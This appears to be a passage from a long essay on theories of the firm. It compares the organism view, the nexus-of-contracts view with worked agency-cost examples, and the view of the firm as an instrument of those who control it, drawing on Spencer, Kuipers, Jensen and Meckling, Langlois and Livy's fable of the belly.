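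The analogy fits the replacement of parts nearly as well. *The Firm as an Interactor*, by the economists Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), explains that a firm can keep working while its staff changes because each person's habits serve as cues for other people's. When a warehouse clerk puts a delivery note in a certain tray, a colleague in accounts knows to pay the supplier. If the clerk leaves, the colleague will soon complain about the empty tray, and the new clerk will learn the habit. But a body grows its own new cells, nearly all with the same genes, whereas a firm hires adults whom other people have raised and trained, and who may keep pursuing their own plans.

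A firm's boundary is harder to place than an animal's. It is sharp in law, because legal personality and entity shielding settle which machines belong to the firm and which to its shareholders or suppliers. But Boisot and Cohen, in *Shall I Compare Thee to … an Organization?*, point out that outsourcing and alliances now extend the organisation of production far beyond this line. A contractor's staff may work for years inside a car plant, following the car maker's schedule, without being part of the car maker. The legal boundary encloses what the firm owns, which may be only a small part of what it needs to make a car, whereas an animal's skin encloses most of what keeps it alive.

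Firms also take in resources, turning materials, labour and money into products, and they need a surplus to grow. Spencer compared profit to the excess of nutrition over waste in a living body. He observed that a wool district cannot expand if it receives only enough for its cloth to replace worn-out machinery. He also noted that organs compete for blood, which is why a heavy meal makes people drowsy, and that industries compete for capital in the same way. Departments compete for a firm's budget too. The comparison is weaker for how the surplus is used. An animal uses its surplus to grow, store fat or reproduce, while a firm may pay much of its surplus to shareholders, who can spend it as they like.

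A firm's counterpart to sensing and response is managers studying sales figures, customer complaints and market research before giving orders. Boisot and Cohen report that Serebriakoff coined the word "org" in 1975 to cover both organisms and organisations, because each has a kind of brain between its sensing and its acting. Firms vary in how well they sense and respond. The retail chains that DellaVigna and Gentzkow studied hardly responded to differences between neighbourhoods when they set prices, whereas even a simple animal can respond to conditions on one side of its body without responding the same way on the other.

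The last likeness is a tendency to survive. Firms hold cash reserves, buy insurance, cut costs in a recession and lobby against laws that threaten them. People inside the firm do all this, often because their wages depend on it. It is less clear that the firm itself has any drive to survive.

### Kuipers's artificial creatures

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers is one writer who likens firms to living organisms. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), he wrote that people worry about intelligent robots taking over the world, but few notice that we already share it with artificial intelligent creatures, namely corporations. Following a leading AI textbook, he defined an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. He wrote that people make up a corporation somewhat as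 cells, tissues and organs make up a human being. He classed business corporations as one species of a genus that also includes unions, churches and governments.

Kuipers also described how such an organism knows things and reasons. Some of its knowledge is in databases and memos, but most is in the minds and skills of its people, including their sense of how things are done there. Some of its reasoning follows fixed business processes. In other cases one person decides and colleagues check the decision against the firm's goals before anyone acts. He thought firms vary in how independent they are of particular people. A tiny company does only what its founders do, while a large one can dismiss its founder, as Apple dismissed Steve Jobs.

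He argued that corporations have a survival drive because they live in "a world of Darwinian selection", which naturally produces one. He called wealth a corporation's "life's blood", and noted that shareholders threaten its existence if they cash out in large numbers, so it has to persuade them to keep their money in. But selection can favor firms that are good at surviving even if they have no drive to survive. If a recession bankrupts every builder with little cash, the surviving builders will have large reserves, even if the only reason is that their owners hadn't got round to spending the money.

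The takeover cases that Kuipers discusses also complicate his claim. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a board to fight a takeover that threatened the company's policy or effectiveness, if its response was reasonable. A year later the same court held that once the sale of a company is inevitable, the board's duty is to get the highest price for the shareholders. Directors may therefore have to arrange the end of their firm's independence on the best available terms, which is something animals do not do.

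Kuipers also had reservations. He insisted that a corporation is not a person and suggested replacing "legal person" with "legal agent". He thought it unlikely that a corporation could be conscious in any meaningful sense. He argued that it has no conscience, the ability to understand, feel and regret what one has done wrong, because it cannot feel pain, fear, shame or guilt. He also denied that it has imagination, the ability to picture something that does not yet exist. Jobs could picture the products he wanted, and Kuipers did not think a committee could do this nearly as well. A corporation relies on the imagination of its people, and he hoped it could learn to rely on their moral sense too, instead of putting profit above it.

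Kuipers's point about imagination is hard to reconcile with the rest of his account. If what an engineer knows counts as the firm's knowledge, it is unclear why what Jobs imagined should not count as Apple's imagination. Kuipers could reply that the firm's knowledge is spread over many people and combined by its procedures, while Jobs alone imagined the new product. That reply would work well for Apple under Jobs, but less well for an aircraft maker, where hundreds of people may each imagine a part of the next airliner. His point about conscience does not have this problem, because it depends on feeling, and he gives no reason to think that the feelings of separate people combine into a feeling of the firm.

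### Routines as the firm's inheritance

Kuipers took it for granted that corporations evolve. To evolve in Darwin's sense, firms must vary, some of their differences must be passed on, and the differences must affect which differences are passed on most. The economists Nelson and Winter developed a theory of this kind in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), treating a firm's routines as its genes.

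Suppose one supermarket chain orders bread every evening based on that day's sales, while another lets each manager guess once a week how much to order. The first chain throws away less bread and makes more money. It opens new shops and trains their staff to order every evening, while the second closes shops. After ten years, evening ordering is much more common, even if nobody in the industry has worked out why some chains did better.

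Hodgson and Knudsen tried to make the comparison with genes exact. They define a routine as an organised group's disposition to act in a certain way when prompted. A routine is therefore different from the behaviour it produces, and it still exists when the factory is empty. For one routine to be a copy of another, the original must help to cause the copy, the two must be similar, the information that makes them similar must come from the original, and the process must turn one routine into two. Evening ordering meets these conditions when the chain trains staff for a new shop, or when a rival hires one of its managers and adopts the system.

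Genes do not meet predators or find food. Organisms do, and their success determines which genes become common. Biologists and philosophers call the thing that gets copied a replicator and the thing that deals with the world as a unit an interactor. Hodgson and Knudsen argue that firms are the interactors for routines. They write *p*<sub>i,j</sub> for the probability that *i* comes to an end if *j* does, and ε for a small positive number. A firm *w* then has to meet four conditions:

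- For each of its routines *r*, *p*<sub>r,w</sub> ≥ 1 − ε. If the firm ends, its routines almost certainly end too.
- Each routine is part of the firm and deals with the outside world through it.
- For any other replicator or interactor *x*, both *p*<sub>x,w</sub> and *p*<sub>w,x</sub> are less than ε. Nothing else is likely to end because the firm does, or to bring the firm down by ending.
- The firm's properties determine how many successors its routines can expect in a given environment.

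Employees' personal habits are not part of the firm in this sense, because people keep them when the firm fails. A team within a firm is usually not an interactor, because it would probably not survive the firm's collapse and so does not meet the third condition. Hodgson and Knudsen conclude that the firm is normally the unit that competition selects.

Hodgson and Knudsen's third condition excludes more firms than they mention. It rules out a plumbing company that would close if its owner died, and a parts maker with a single customer. The first condition has a different problem. When one firm buys another, some of the bought firm's teams and routines may survive inside the buyer. Hodgson and Knudsen therefore decide that a takeover does not end a firm, and that a firm ends only when it loses all coherence and structure. But routines are a large part of a firm's structure, so this makes it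 true almost by definition that they end when the firm does.

They concede that routines last less long than genes and are copied less accurately. People also copy what they see others do, including recent improvements, so a firm can pass on what it has learned. Nelson also stresses that innovation and selection in business are to a considerable degree deliberate and often guided by good knowledge. A chain's managers can see evening ordering work elsewhere and adopt it the next month, which a finch cannot do with another finch's beak. A routine may therefore spread because firms without it failed or because their managers decided to adopt it, and only the first resembles natural selection among animals.

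### Selection within firms and between them

A second complication is that people also compete inside firms. The biologist David Sloan Wilson is a leading defender of multilevel selection, the theory that selection can act on individuals and groups at the same time, often in opposite directions. ProSocial World's *The Business World Needs Multilevel Selection (MLS) Theory* (2018) applies the theory to companies, using a Monopoly tournament as an example. In an ordinary game, each player tries to bankrupt the others. In a tournament where the prize goes to the table whose players together develop their properties fastest, players make nearly every decision differently.

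An invented example shows how the two levels can conflict. Firms A and B each have 100 employees. In A, 80 of them share what they know with colleagues, and in B only 20 do. Within each firm, people who keep their knowledge to themselves win more promotions and others copy them, so the proportion who share falls to 75% in A and 15% in B. But sharing makes a firm more productive, so A grows to 200 employees while B shrinks to 40. Across the two firms, 156 of 240 employees now share, so the proportion has risen from 50% to 65% even though it fell within each firm.

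The gain will not last if A's internal decline continues, since A now employs most of the people. For the gain to last, competition between firms has to keep outweighing competition within them. Stoelhorst's *An Evolutionary Theory of the Firm* uses this to explain why firms exist. He argues that humans evolved moral feelings and social norms that restrain selfishness, and that firms are modern legal forms that make use of them. ProSocial World calls it "naïve group selection" to assume that competition among firms simply replaces the worst with the best, because what helps an employee may hurt her unit, and what helps the unit may hurt the company.

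The theory gives the organism view some support, but it implies that a firm resembles an organism only to the extent that competition among its members is weak compared with competition among firms. Organisms have elaborate ways of suppressing conflict among their cells. Selection between groups is strong only if the groups are cohesive, and firms have particular difficulty staying cohesive because people can change employers.

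### Mergers and missing offspring

Unlike animals, firms have no regular way of producing offspring. The nearest thing is a spin-off, in which a company turns one of its divisions into a separate firm. This resembles reproduction in the freshwater hydra, which Spencer described as growing a bud that takes on the parent's form and drops off. But most new firms are started by founders rather than by a parent company, although the founders may bring routines from their old jobs. Hodgson and Knudsen deliberately leave open whether firms themselves reproduce.

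Their theory doesn't need an answer, since routines can spread through a growing firm or from one firm to another. The lack of an answer is a bigger problem for the organism analogy, because if routines can spread without firms having offspring, then a population of routines evolves, and firms are only the places where they are used. Copying a rival's routine has at least one parallel in nature, since bacteria also pick up genes from their neighbours. A parallel is harder to find for a firm that sells a working division to a competitor and keeps operating, or one that owns a third of another firm. Kuipers himself noted that corporations split, merge and own one another in ways that have no counterpart in individual humans.

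Firms also differ from Spencer's societies in how they begin. Spencer thought societies grow without anyone planning them, and he criticised Hobbes for describing the state as an organism in its nature but a machine in its history. Hobbes's combination is about right for firms. Founders draw up articles and decide who will do what, and a later board can quickly abolish a division. But customs that nobody designed also develop alongside the plan, and some of them survive reorganisation.

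### Whether firms grow old

People often call a company young, mature or past its prime. In adult humans, the death rate doubles about every ten years. If firms aged the same way, old firms would be much more likely than younger ones to die in a given year.

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, tested this on 26,561 publicly traded North American companies, using records from 1950 to 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a commercial database and as dead when it stopped. They found that the death rate hardly depended on age. If a constant fraction λ of the surviving companies dies each year, the proportion still alive after *t* years is about

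*S*(*t*) = *e*<sup>−λt</sup>,

and half are gone after (ln 2)/λ years. One of their estimates of λ was 0.058, which gives a half-life of about twelve years. Other methods that took account of companies still alive at the end gave between ten and eleven years, and Daepp and colleagues regard about ten as typical in every business sector. With a ten-year half-life, a quarter of the companies remain after twenty years and an eighth after thirty. A company that has been listed for thirty years has the same chance of lasting another ten as one that was listed last year.

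Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021) reports that only 19 of 1,513 UK companies survived the seventy years after 1948. This is consistent with a constant death rate and a half-life of about eleven years, although a single survival figure cannot show that the rate was constant.

"Death" here usually does not mean failure. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1% of the deaths that Daepp and colleagues counted, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8%. Another 15.2% were companies that became unlisted. Daepp and colleagues found a roughly constant rate both for mergers and for other causes, so the result does not come merely from combining them. But if the bought company's factories, staff and routines carry on under a new owner, its "death" is more like a marriage than the death of an old animal.

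"Age" also has an unusual meaning, because it is counted from when a company enters the database. A brewery that first sold shares to the public at the age of eighty would count as newborn. This may help to explain why Prieto, Sarabia and Calderín-Ojeda (2020), in *The risk of death in newborn businesses during the first years in market*, found that age matters a good deal early on. They used US census data on businesses that opened between 1977 and 2011. Of the 522,626 that were new in March 2011, 19% closed within a year, while about 10% of those that reached the age of four closed in the following year. Most companies that sell shares to the public have already survived this period. However, the census counts establishments, which are single places of business, so when a healthy supermarket chain closes a new shop, the closure is recorded as a death even though the chain survives.

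The findings in Richmond and Roehner's *On the Mortality of Companies* (2022) suit the organism view much better. Richmond and Roehner found that the death rate falls until a company is about twenty to thirty years old and then rises, as it does in humans after childhood. The evidence for the fall comes from large samples of American start-ups, but the evidence for the rise comes from only 53 companies that were in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, in 1984 and had gone by 2021. Leaving out the survivors is a serious problem because they should count among the companies that could have died at each age. Without them, the death rate looks too high, especially at great ages. When Daepp and colleagues left out survivors, their half-life estimate fell to seven years. Richmond and Roehner also calculate from their trend that a company could live at most 283 years if nobody took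 it over, but the Japanese builder Kongo Gumi, reputedly founded in 578, did not go into liquidation until 2006.

The larger study is therefore the better guide for listed companies, and it does not support the idea that they become frail with time. It does not rule out aging, however. Some sociologists think that firms accumulate rules and become less agile, and this could be happening while experience and size make them safer. Companies may also differ in strength from the start, and if the weak ones die early, the strength of the survivors could hide a risk that rises with age in each company. Still, someone who predicts that a firm will soon fail because it has been listed for fifty years is relying on the analogy rather than on evidence.

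### Whom the whole is for

Spencer also listed four differences between societies and organisms, and he tried to play down each of them. The first is that societies have no definite shape, but he noted that many plants don't either. The second is that a society's members are physically separate, but so are the cells of some simple creatures that live scattered through jelly. The third is that people move about, but the positions they hold stay in place. The fourth, which he found much harder to dismiss, is that only a special tissue has feeling in an animal, whereas every member of a society has it.

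He qualified even this point in two ways. In the lowest animals, which have no nervous system, all the parts share whatever sensitivity there is. He also claimed, without evidence, that labourers feel less than educated people do. Neither point changed his conclusion. He argued that it is right for the parts of an animal to serve the whole because the whole can be happy or miserable. Since a society "has no corporate consciousness" and its members cannot lose their own, he concluded that the state exists for its citizens and that nobody may sacrifice their welfare to its supposed good.

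The same reasoning applies to a firm, if a firm has no feelings of its own. A body does not wrong the skin cells it sheds, but when the washing-machine maker closes its oldest plant, 600 people lose their jobs. The firm's better health cannot by itself justify the closure, because the firm cannot feel the benefit. Any justification has to rest on gains to people, such as workers at the other three plants, customers or shareholders. Spencer's argument does not tell us how to weigh these people against the 600. It depends on who can feel, so it gives shareholders no special claim merely because they own the shares.

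## The view that a firm is only people and their agreements

Spencer denied that a society has feelings, but he assumed that societies exist. Economists of the contract school, who hold the third view, doubt that a firm exists except as a name and a legal device. In their account, there is nothing more to the washing-machine maker than its workers, executives, lenders and shareholders and the many agreements they have made.

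### A meeting point for contracts

Jensen and Meckling (1976) gave the best-known version of this view in *Theory of the Firm*. They complained that economics had a theory of markets but none of firms. Textbooks treated the firm as a "black box" that chose the most profitable level of output, and did not explain why people with conflicting aims would produce that result. They proposed that a firm is a legal fiction, a device that lets the law treat an organisation as if it were one individual. This fiction serves as a nexus, or meeting point, for contracts among individuals. Universities, cities and the Post Office are also fictions of this kind. A business firm differs from them because people hold shares in whatever is left after it has paid everyone else, and can usually sell those shares without asking the other parties.

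If a firm is only people and their agreements, it makes little sense to ask who is inside it and who is outside. A family that buys a washing machine with a guarantee still has a contract with the maker after delivery, and so does the driver who delivered it. Shops that want their relationship with the customer to end at the sale have to state that all sales are final.

The definition also changes what we mean by a firm's behaviour, which Jensen and Meckling compared to the behaviour of a market. When frost damages the wheat harvest, the price rises because farmers hold back grain and millers bid for what is left, though the market itself has no goal. Jensen and Meckling thought a decision such as closing a plant comes about in the same way, as people with different aims adjust to one another within their contracts. They therefore called it "seriously misleading" to ask what the firm's goal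 should be, or whether it has a social responsibility, because such questions treat the firm as a person.

Gindis (2020), in *On the origins, meaning and influence of Jensen and Meckling's definition*, traces this position to a public argument about the duties of business. The economist Milton Friedman had written in 1970 that executives work for the shareholders and should not spend the shareholders' money on good causes. Jensen and Meckling agreed, and accepted an invitation to give a provocative lecture along the same lines. But while working on it, they found they could not honestly say that firms maximise profit. Jensen later explained that "firms don't act, only individuals act", and the many individuals in a firm were unlikely to behave together like one profit-seeker. Their argument against corporate social responsibility therefore also counted against the textbook model of the profit-maximising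 firm.

Economists often cited the definition but made little use of it, while a new generation of lawyers trained in economics built a theory of company law on it. The 1976 paper was mainly an attempt to explain how firms behave without assuming that they want anything. The business website ProMarket points out that the paper did not campaign for more independent boards or for executive pay tied to share prices, although readers have since credited it with calling for both.

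### What it costs to delegate

The explanation starts with delegation. A principal hands a task to a delegate (the economists' "agent"), along with the power to make some of the decisions. If both look after their own interests, the delegate will not always decide as the principal would like. Jensen and Meckling defined agency costs as the sum of three things:

- *Monitoring costs*: what the principal spends on controlling the delegate, for example through audits, budget limits and pay schemes.
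- *Bonding costs*: what the delegate spends on reassuring the principal, for example by guaranteeing compensation for any harm.
- *Residual loss*: what the principal still loses because the delegate's decisions are not the ones that would be best for her.

These costs arise at every level of a firm, and also in universities, trade unions and governments. Jensen and Meckling remarked that the costs had arisen between the two of them in writing the paper. Their main example was an owner-manager who sells some of the firm's shares and stays in charge. Besides the profits, he may enjoy thick carpets, a bigger computer than the work needs, or buying supplies from his friends.

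Suppose that a founder owns all of a firm that would be worth €20 million if she took no perks of this kind. Perks that cost the firm €*F* million are worth €2√*F* million to her, so each extra euro of them brings less enjoyment than the one before. She chooses *F* to make

2√*F* − *F*

as large as possible, which gives *F* = 1. She spends €1 million on perks that she values at €2 million, a net gain of €1 million. Nobody has grounds for complaint, because the money is hers.

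She then sells 40% of the shares. The other shareholders now bear 40 cents of every euro she spends on perks, so she maximises

2√*F* − 0.6*F*,

and chooses *F* = 1/0.6², or about 2.78. These perks are worth €3.33 million to her and cost the firm €2.78 million. The net gain to her and the other shareholders together has fallen from €1 million to about €0.56 million, and the difference of €0.44 million is the agency cost. In general, if she keeps a fraction *α* of the shares, the cost is (1/*α* − 1)² million. It is less than €3,000 if she keeps 95%, but a full €1 million if she keeps half, which wipes out the gain.

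The founder bears this whole loss if the buyers foresee it. If they thought that she would go on taking €1 million in perks, they would value the firm at €19 million and pay €7.6 million for their 40%, but the firm would turn out to be worth only €17.22 million, and their shares €6.89 million. Buyers who foresee this will offer only €6.89 million. The founder then has that sum in cash, shares worth €10.33 million, and perks that she values at €3.33 million, which makes €20.56 million. Before the sale, her firm and her perks were together worth €21 million to her. The buyers' shares are worth what they paid, so the loss of €0.44 million is all hers.

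She may still want to sell if she can gain more than €444,000 by using the cash elsewhere. She also has a reason to accept limits on her perks. Suppose annual audits costing €100,000 in total would keep her perks down to €1.5 million. The remaining loss would be about €51,000, so agency costs would fall from €444,000 to €151,000, and she would keep the saving if she committed to the audits before the sale. Jensen and Meckling used this reasoning to explain why managers hire independent auditors and send accounts to shareholders even when no law requires it.

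The result depends on buyers forecasting correctly on average. If the founder later spends more on private jets than anyone expected, existing shareholders will pay for part of it. Jensen and Meckling also doubted that perks were the most important conflict. An owner with a smaller stake has less reason to take on the worry and effort of finding new business, and an auditor will not easily notice a missed opportunity.

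Nobody in the example planned the outcome. The buyers would have liked fewer perks, and before the sale the founder would gladly have promised to limit hers to €1 million if she could have made the promise binding. The spending rose because her share fell. Asking why the firm wanted thick carpets would not explain the spending, which is what Jensen and Meckling meant by comparing a firm with a market.

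### Why joint work needs a monitor

Jensen and Meckling built on a 1972 article by Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, economists at the University of California, Los Angeles. Ronald Coase had argued in 1937 that firms replace bargaining with orders and take on an activity when giving orders costs less than using the market. Alchian and Demsetz denied that employers have any special power to give orders. On their account, a manager who tells a clerk to type a letter is like a shopper who tells a grocer which tin of tuna she wants. If the clerk or grocer refuses, the manager or shopper can only take her business elsewhere.

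Alchian and Demsetz thought the distinctive feature of a firm was joint work in which each person's contribution is hard to measure. When two people carry a washing machine upstairs, the customer can see that it has arrived but not who did most of the lifting. Each of them gets all the benefit of slacking off, while the other bears part of the loss. Both may therefore be better off if they pay a third person to watch them.

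The monitor might slack off too. In Alchian and Demsetz's solution, she keeps whatever remains after she has paid the others, so she gains by preventing slacking. She also needs the right to change or end any member's contract without renegotiating with the rest, and the right to sell her position. She is the employer in a traditional small business. She is at the centre because she is the one party to everybody's contract, and her authority consists only of those contracts.

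The theory suits a removals company run by its owner. It suits a large listed company less well, because the shareholders receive what is left over but salaried managers do most of the monitoring. Jensen and Meckling wanted to explain listed companies, and they thought that Alchian and Demsetz had put too much weight on joint work. A bank that lends to a firm, for example, has to monitor it even though nobody at the bank helps to make the firm's products.

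### Ludwig on acting through someone else

If a firm is only people and their agreements, it is not obvious what it means to say that the firm signed a contract. The American philosopher Kirk Ludwig has an answer that fits the contract view, although he reached it by studying language and action. In *Proxy Agency in Collective Action* (2014), he considers a group that announces something through a spokesperson. Most members say nothing, yet the group has made an announcement. This seems to refute the idea that when a group does something, its members do it together.

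Ludwig replies that being a spokesperson is a role, and that roles exist because people accept a rule, in this case that certain words from one person, in the right circumstances, count as the group's announcement. The other members contribute by keeping the rule in force, somewhat as people make a banknote valuable by being willing to accept it. The announcement therefore expresses the agency of all the members, and no further agent is needed to make it.

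A firm's contracts work in much the same way. When the sales director signs an order for 10,000 washing machines, her signature binds the firm because the directors have authorised her to sign and because customers and courts recognise that authority. If she signs an identical order a month after leaving the firm, she normally commits only herself. French used similar facts to argue that firms have intentions. On Ludwig's account, the rules determine which human acts count as the firm's, and we don't need to attribute intentions to the firm as well.

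The members of a large firm are harder to identify. A nurse whose pension fund owns shares in the washing-machine maker has never accepted a rule about its sales director, and may not know that she has a stake in the company. A defender of Ludwig could say that she accepts company law in general, but so does nearly everyone else in the country, including people who had no part in selling the 10,000 washing machines. The proxy account is more convincing for a partnership of five architects. It also doesn't settle what a proxy should say when the members' votes contradict one another, as in the discursive dilemma.

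### Whether a legal fiction can be real

In his 2009 article, Gindis objects that the contract school moves too quickly from facts about firms to the conclusion that firms do not exist. Firms have vague boundaries, but so do mountains, and mountains exist. A firm is a person only by a fiction of law, but as Machen had argued, the firm itself may still be real, just as a ship is real even though a court in a maritime case can treat it as the defendant.

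Gindis also questions how something that is only a word could be the common party to thousands of contracts. Contract-school writers often describe a firm as both a *set* of contracts and a *nexus* of contracts, as if these were the same. A set of contracts needs only the people who signed them, while a nexus needs something in the middle that each of them contracts with. Jensen and Meckling could draw on Ludwig to answer that this something is a rule about whose signature counts.

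The economist John Moore also doubted this view, pointing out that if firms are a mirage, it is hard to explain why they spend so much on merging and breaking up. He and Oliver Hart identified a firm with the assets it owns, which at least gives it a clear boundary. Gindis thinks this makes the same mistake of reducing a firm to a collection, now of assets instead of people and their agreements. Hart wrote that a firm's machines and buildings are the glue that holds it together, but a collection cannot hold itself together, and this one leaves out the people.

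Alchian wrote that it is "not silly" to say that a new firm comes into existence whenever a new shareholder joins. By that standard, a large listed company would become a new firm many times a day, and a supplier who delivered steel to it would soon be owed money by a firm that no longer existed. Gindis points out that a firm can outlast all of its members. This is a good argument against identifying a firm with a particular set of people and contracts. It does less to distinguish firms from markets, since the wheat market has also outlasted generations of farmers and millers.

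Gindis uses law to argue that firms and markets differ in kind. Two divisions of the same company cannot own property separately or sue each other, so when one sends the other a batch of motors, no sale takes place. Markets consist partly of firms trading with one another, but on this account no firm has a market inside it. The argument is convincing for ownership, but it does not settle whether people behave differently inside a firm than in a market, which was Jensen and Meckling's main subject.

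### What private contracts could not achieve

Law also matters because a firm's members could not create all of it by agreement, which they should be able to do if it really consisted of agreements. The hardest part to create this way is entity shielding, which prevents a shareholder's personal creditors from seizing the firm's machines. Every shareholder would have to persuade her bank, her landlord and all her other creditors, including possible future ones, to leave the firm's property alone. Langlois (2026), in *The Corporation as an Evolved Organizational Design*, takes this argument from the legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman and accepts their conclusion that this would cost far too much. Limited liability is easier, because a firm can write into each loan that the lender has no claim on the shareholders' houses, but it cannot make such an agreement in advance with accident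 victims, such as a pedestrian hit by one of its vans.

The contract school has some historical support. In 1720, the British Parliament made it very expensive to obtain a company charter, and for the next century many businesses obtained many of the benefits of incorporation by putting their property in the names of trustees instead. In the late nineteenth century, lawyers for Standard Oil, the American company, used trustees to join businesses in different states, until Ohio challenged the arrangement in court and won. These businesses show that people can build something like a corporation without a government charter, but not that they can do it by contract alone. They relied on the law of trusts, which already protected property in a trustee's hands from the trustee's own creditors, even though those creditors had never agreed to this.

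Jensen and Meckling acknowledged in a footnote that statutes and courts affect which contracts people make. They could go further and say that a firm is people, their agreements, and some legal rules that also bind people outside those agreements. This would concede that a firm is more than people and their agreements, but it would not make the firm an agent, because a shell company with no staff benefits from the same rules.

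### The corporation as a protected module

Langlois, an economist at the University of Connecticut, concludes that a corporation cannot be merely a nexus of contracts, and compares it instead to a module in a computer program. Programmers divide a large program into modules that can exchange certain information but cannot interfere with each other's inner workings, so that one module can be rewritten without causing unexpected trouble in the rest. Langlois thinks company law does the same for business. By separating the firm's property from everyone else's, it creates a protected area where people can work together closely, and outsiders can deal with the firm while knowing very little about it. A steel supplier, for example, needs to know that a washing-machine maker owes it money, but not which department will use the steel.

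To explain what belongs inside a module, Langlois draws on the work of Carliss Baldwin, who studies how firms design products and organisations. Before people can sell something, they have to define it, count it and agree on a price. This is easy for 10,000 standard screws but hard for an engineer's half-formed idea about why the drum shakes at high speed, which may be useless or may save the product. Inside the firm, she can discuss the idea with the people on the assembly line without having to sell it to them. It therefore makes sense to draw the boundary around exchanges of this kind and let screws and finished machines cross it.

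This describes the inside of a firm better than Jensen and Meckling's definition does. The engineer and the family with the guarantee both have contracts with the washing-machine maker, but only the engineer's lets the firm use her ideas without pricing each one. The difference is still partly one of degree, since contractors who work for years inside a car plant also pass on half-formed ideas. Langlois accepts that firms share complicated information with outsiders, usually under long-term contracts, and argues only that this costs more than sharing it within the firm.

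He also defends the idea that shareholders own the corporation, but the contract view supports this idea less well than people often suppose. Eugene Fama, a leading member of the contract school, thought that ownership of the firm was "an irrelevant concept" if a firm is only a nexus of contracts. The legal scholars Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout argued that everyone involved should hand authority to a board of directors that does not take orders from any one group, because people who commit themselves to a firm become vulnerable. For example, an engineer who has spent ten years learning about one company's machines is in a weak position if her employer threatens to cut her pay.

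Langlois replies that no contract can foresee everything, so someone must have the right to decide whatever the contracts leave open. He calls the holders of this right the owners if they also have a claim to what remains after everyone else is paid. He thinks shareholders should usually be the owners, because other people can protect themselves better by contract. A bank can demand a mortgage on the factory, but shareholders supply money that managers can use for almost anything. Following Hansmann, he adds that customers or workers own the firm when they are the group that contracts would protect least.

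He also argues that managers do not know in advance which plans will work, and that share trading lets many outsiders bet on whether the managers are right. In the 1960s, American executives assembled conglomerates, groups of unrelated businesses under one management. Investors valued these at less than their parts were worth separately, and buyers later took over many of them and broke them up.

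The case for seeing the firm as a module does not depend on the case for shareholder ownership. A university or a workers' cooperative can also have a legal boundary, its own property and many conversations that nobody prices, and Langlois treats such bodies as corporations. He observes that the United States has grown faster than countries with smaller financial sectors, but this is weak evidence about ownership because these countries differ in many other ways. Whether shareholders own the firm also matters little to this debate. Langlois points out that Roman and American law treated slaves as property and, for some purposes, as persons. Slaves were agents whatever the law said, so being owned does not show that something is not an agent.

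### Whether a market-like outcome can be somebody's act

Jensen and Meckling were right that a firm's conduct can be the unplanned result of many people pursuing their own aims. They inferred that it is a mistake to attribute motives to the firm, but that follows only if nothing that arises this way can be an agent. A person's decision to move house also arises from the activity of billions of cells, none of which wants to move. Jensen and Meckling could answer that cells have no aims of their own, whereas founders and shareholders do. This difference is real, and it means a firm's conduct can always be explained in terms of the people inside it, though that explanation is not necessarily the best one.

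Unlike the wheat market, a firm also has people responsible for correcting its inconsistencies and mistakes. If wheat is much cheaper in Chicago than in Rotterdam, traders will buy it in Chicago and sell it in Rotterdam until the gap narrows, but none of them is responsible for keeping prices consistent. When a board finds that its earlier decisions conflict, the directors are supposed to resolve the conflict and have the authority to do so. Someone outside the board who finds a mistake in the firm's sales forecast can write to the finance department, which may change the forecast and the plans that depend on it if the letter is convincing. The wheat market has no such department, so someone who thinks the price is wrong can only buy or sell.

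In the simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues, the single-agent model predicted best under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, which works much like an auction. The result of a market-like process can therefore closely resemble one agent's choice, at least in a simple model.

In the perks example, the founder's share of the firm is enough to predict what will happen, and a theory about the firm's wishes would add nothing. In Pettit's worker-owned company, the recorded votes on the premises are the better guide. Both kinds of evidence are probably useful for the closure of the washing-machine plant. One would look at what the manager stood to lose to judge whether he exaggerated the savings in his plan, but the board's earlier decisions about money-losing plants would be better evidence of whether it was likely to close the plant whoever managed it.

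## The view that a firm is an instrument of those who control it

The contract school describes a firm as many people making agreements with one another. Supporters of the fourth view think this leaves out power. When the washing-machine maker closed its oldest plant, a few people made the decision and 600 others lost their jobs. Saying that "the firm decided" hides who made the decision and who was harmed by it. Comparing the firm to a living body hides this even more, because people don't usually ask which part of a body made a decision.

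### The fable of the belly

People in power have long used the comparison with a body. The Roman historian Livy, in *Ab urbe condita* (1912 translation), describes how many of the plebs, the common citizens, left Rome in protest and camped outside it. Their main grievance was the treatment of debtors, and the protest is traditionally dated to 494 BC. The senate feared what would happen if a foreign war broke out, so it sent Menenius Agrippa, who was of plebeian origin himself, to talk to them.

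Agrippa told them that the other parts of the body once resented the belly because they thought it did nothing but enjoy the food they brought it. The hands stopped carrying food to the mouth, the mouth refused to take it, and the teeth refused to chew. They meant to starve the belly into obedience, but they wasted away themselves. Then they realised that the belly had been feeding them through the blood. In the version by the Greek writer Plutarch, Agrippa explains that the belly is the senate, whose deliberations bring every citizen something useful.

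In the fable, Agrippa makes a fair point about mutual dependence, but he also assumes that the belly gives back as much as it takes. The dispute was about whether the senate did. A belly can't keep the food for itself, but a senator who has lent money can choose how to treat a debtor who can't repay. An executive who tells employees that high pay at the top keeps the whole company healthy is making Agrippa's argument, and the employees would need to see figures to judge it.

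Livy reports that the comparison won the plebs over, but they also negotiated a settlement that gave them magistrates of their own, the tribunes, whom nobody could lawfully harm and who could protect them against the consuls. The fable has no equivalent, since the body ends with the same organs it began with. Rome needed the new office because the plebs had interests that they could not trust the patricians to look after.

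### Morgan's charges against the organism image

The organisation theorist Gareth Morgan made a similar complaint about modern management in *Images of Organization* (1986). He described eight ways of picturing an organisation, including as a machine, an organism, a political system and an instrument of domination. He thought each picture helps people notice some things but leads them to miss others. The organism picture draws attention to an organisation's survival and its fit with its surroundings, but it also encourages people "to believe in a state of unity where everyone is pulling together" (quoted in Case, Gaggiotti and colleagues, *Of tropes, totems and taboos*, 2017).

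Morgan thought firms rarely have this unity. *The Technostructure vs. Morgan's Metaphors* summarises his reasons, some of which come from the sociologist Tom Burns. Most modern organisations require people to cooperate while competing for budgets and promotions. The organisation chart shows who cooperates with whom, but it is also a career ladder with fewer places on each higher rung. When two managers both want the one post above them, the structure creates their conflict, and better communication would not resolve it.

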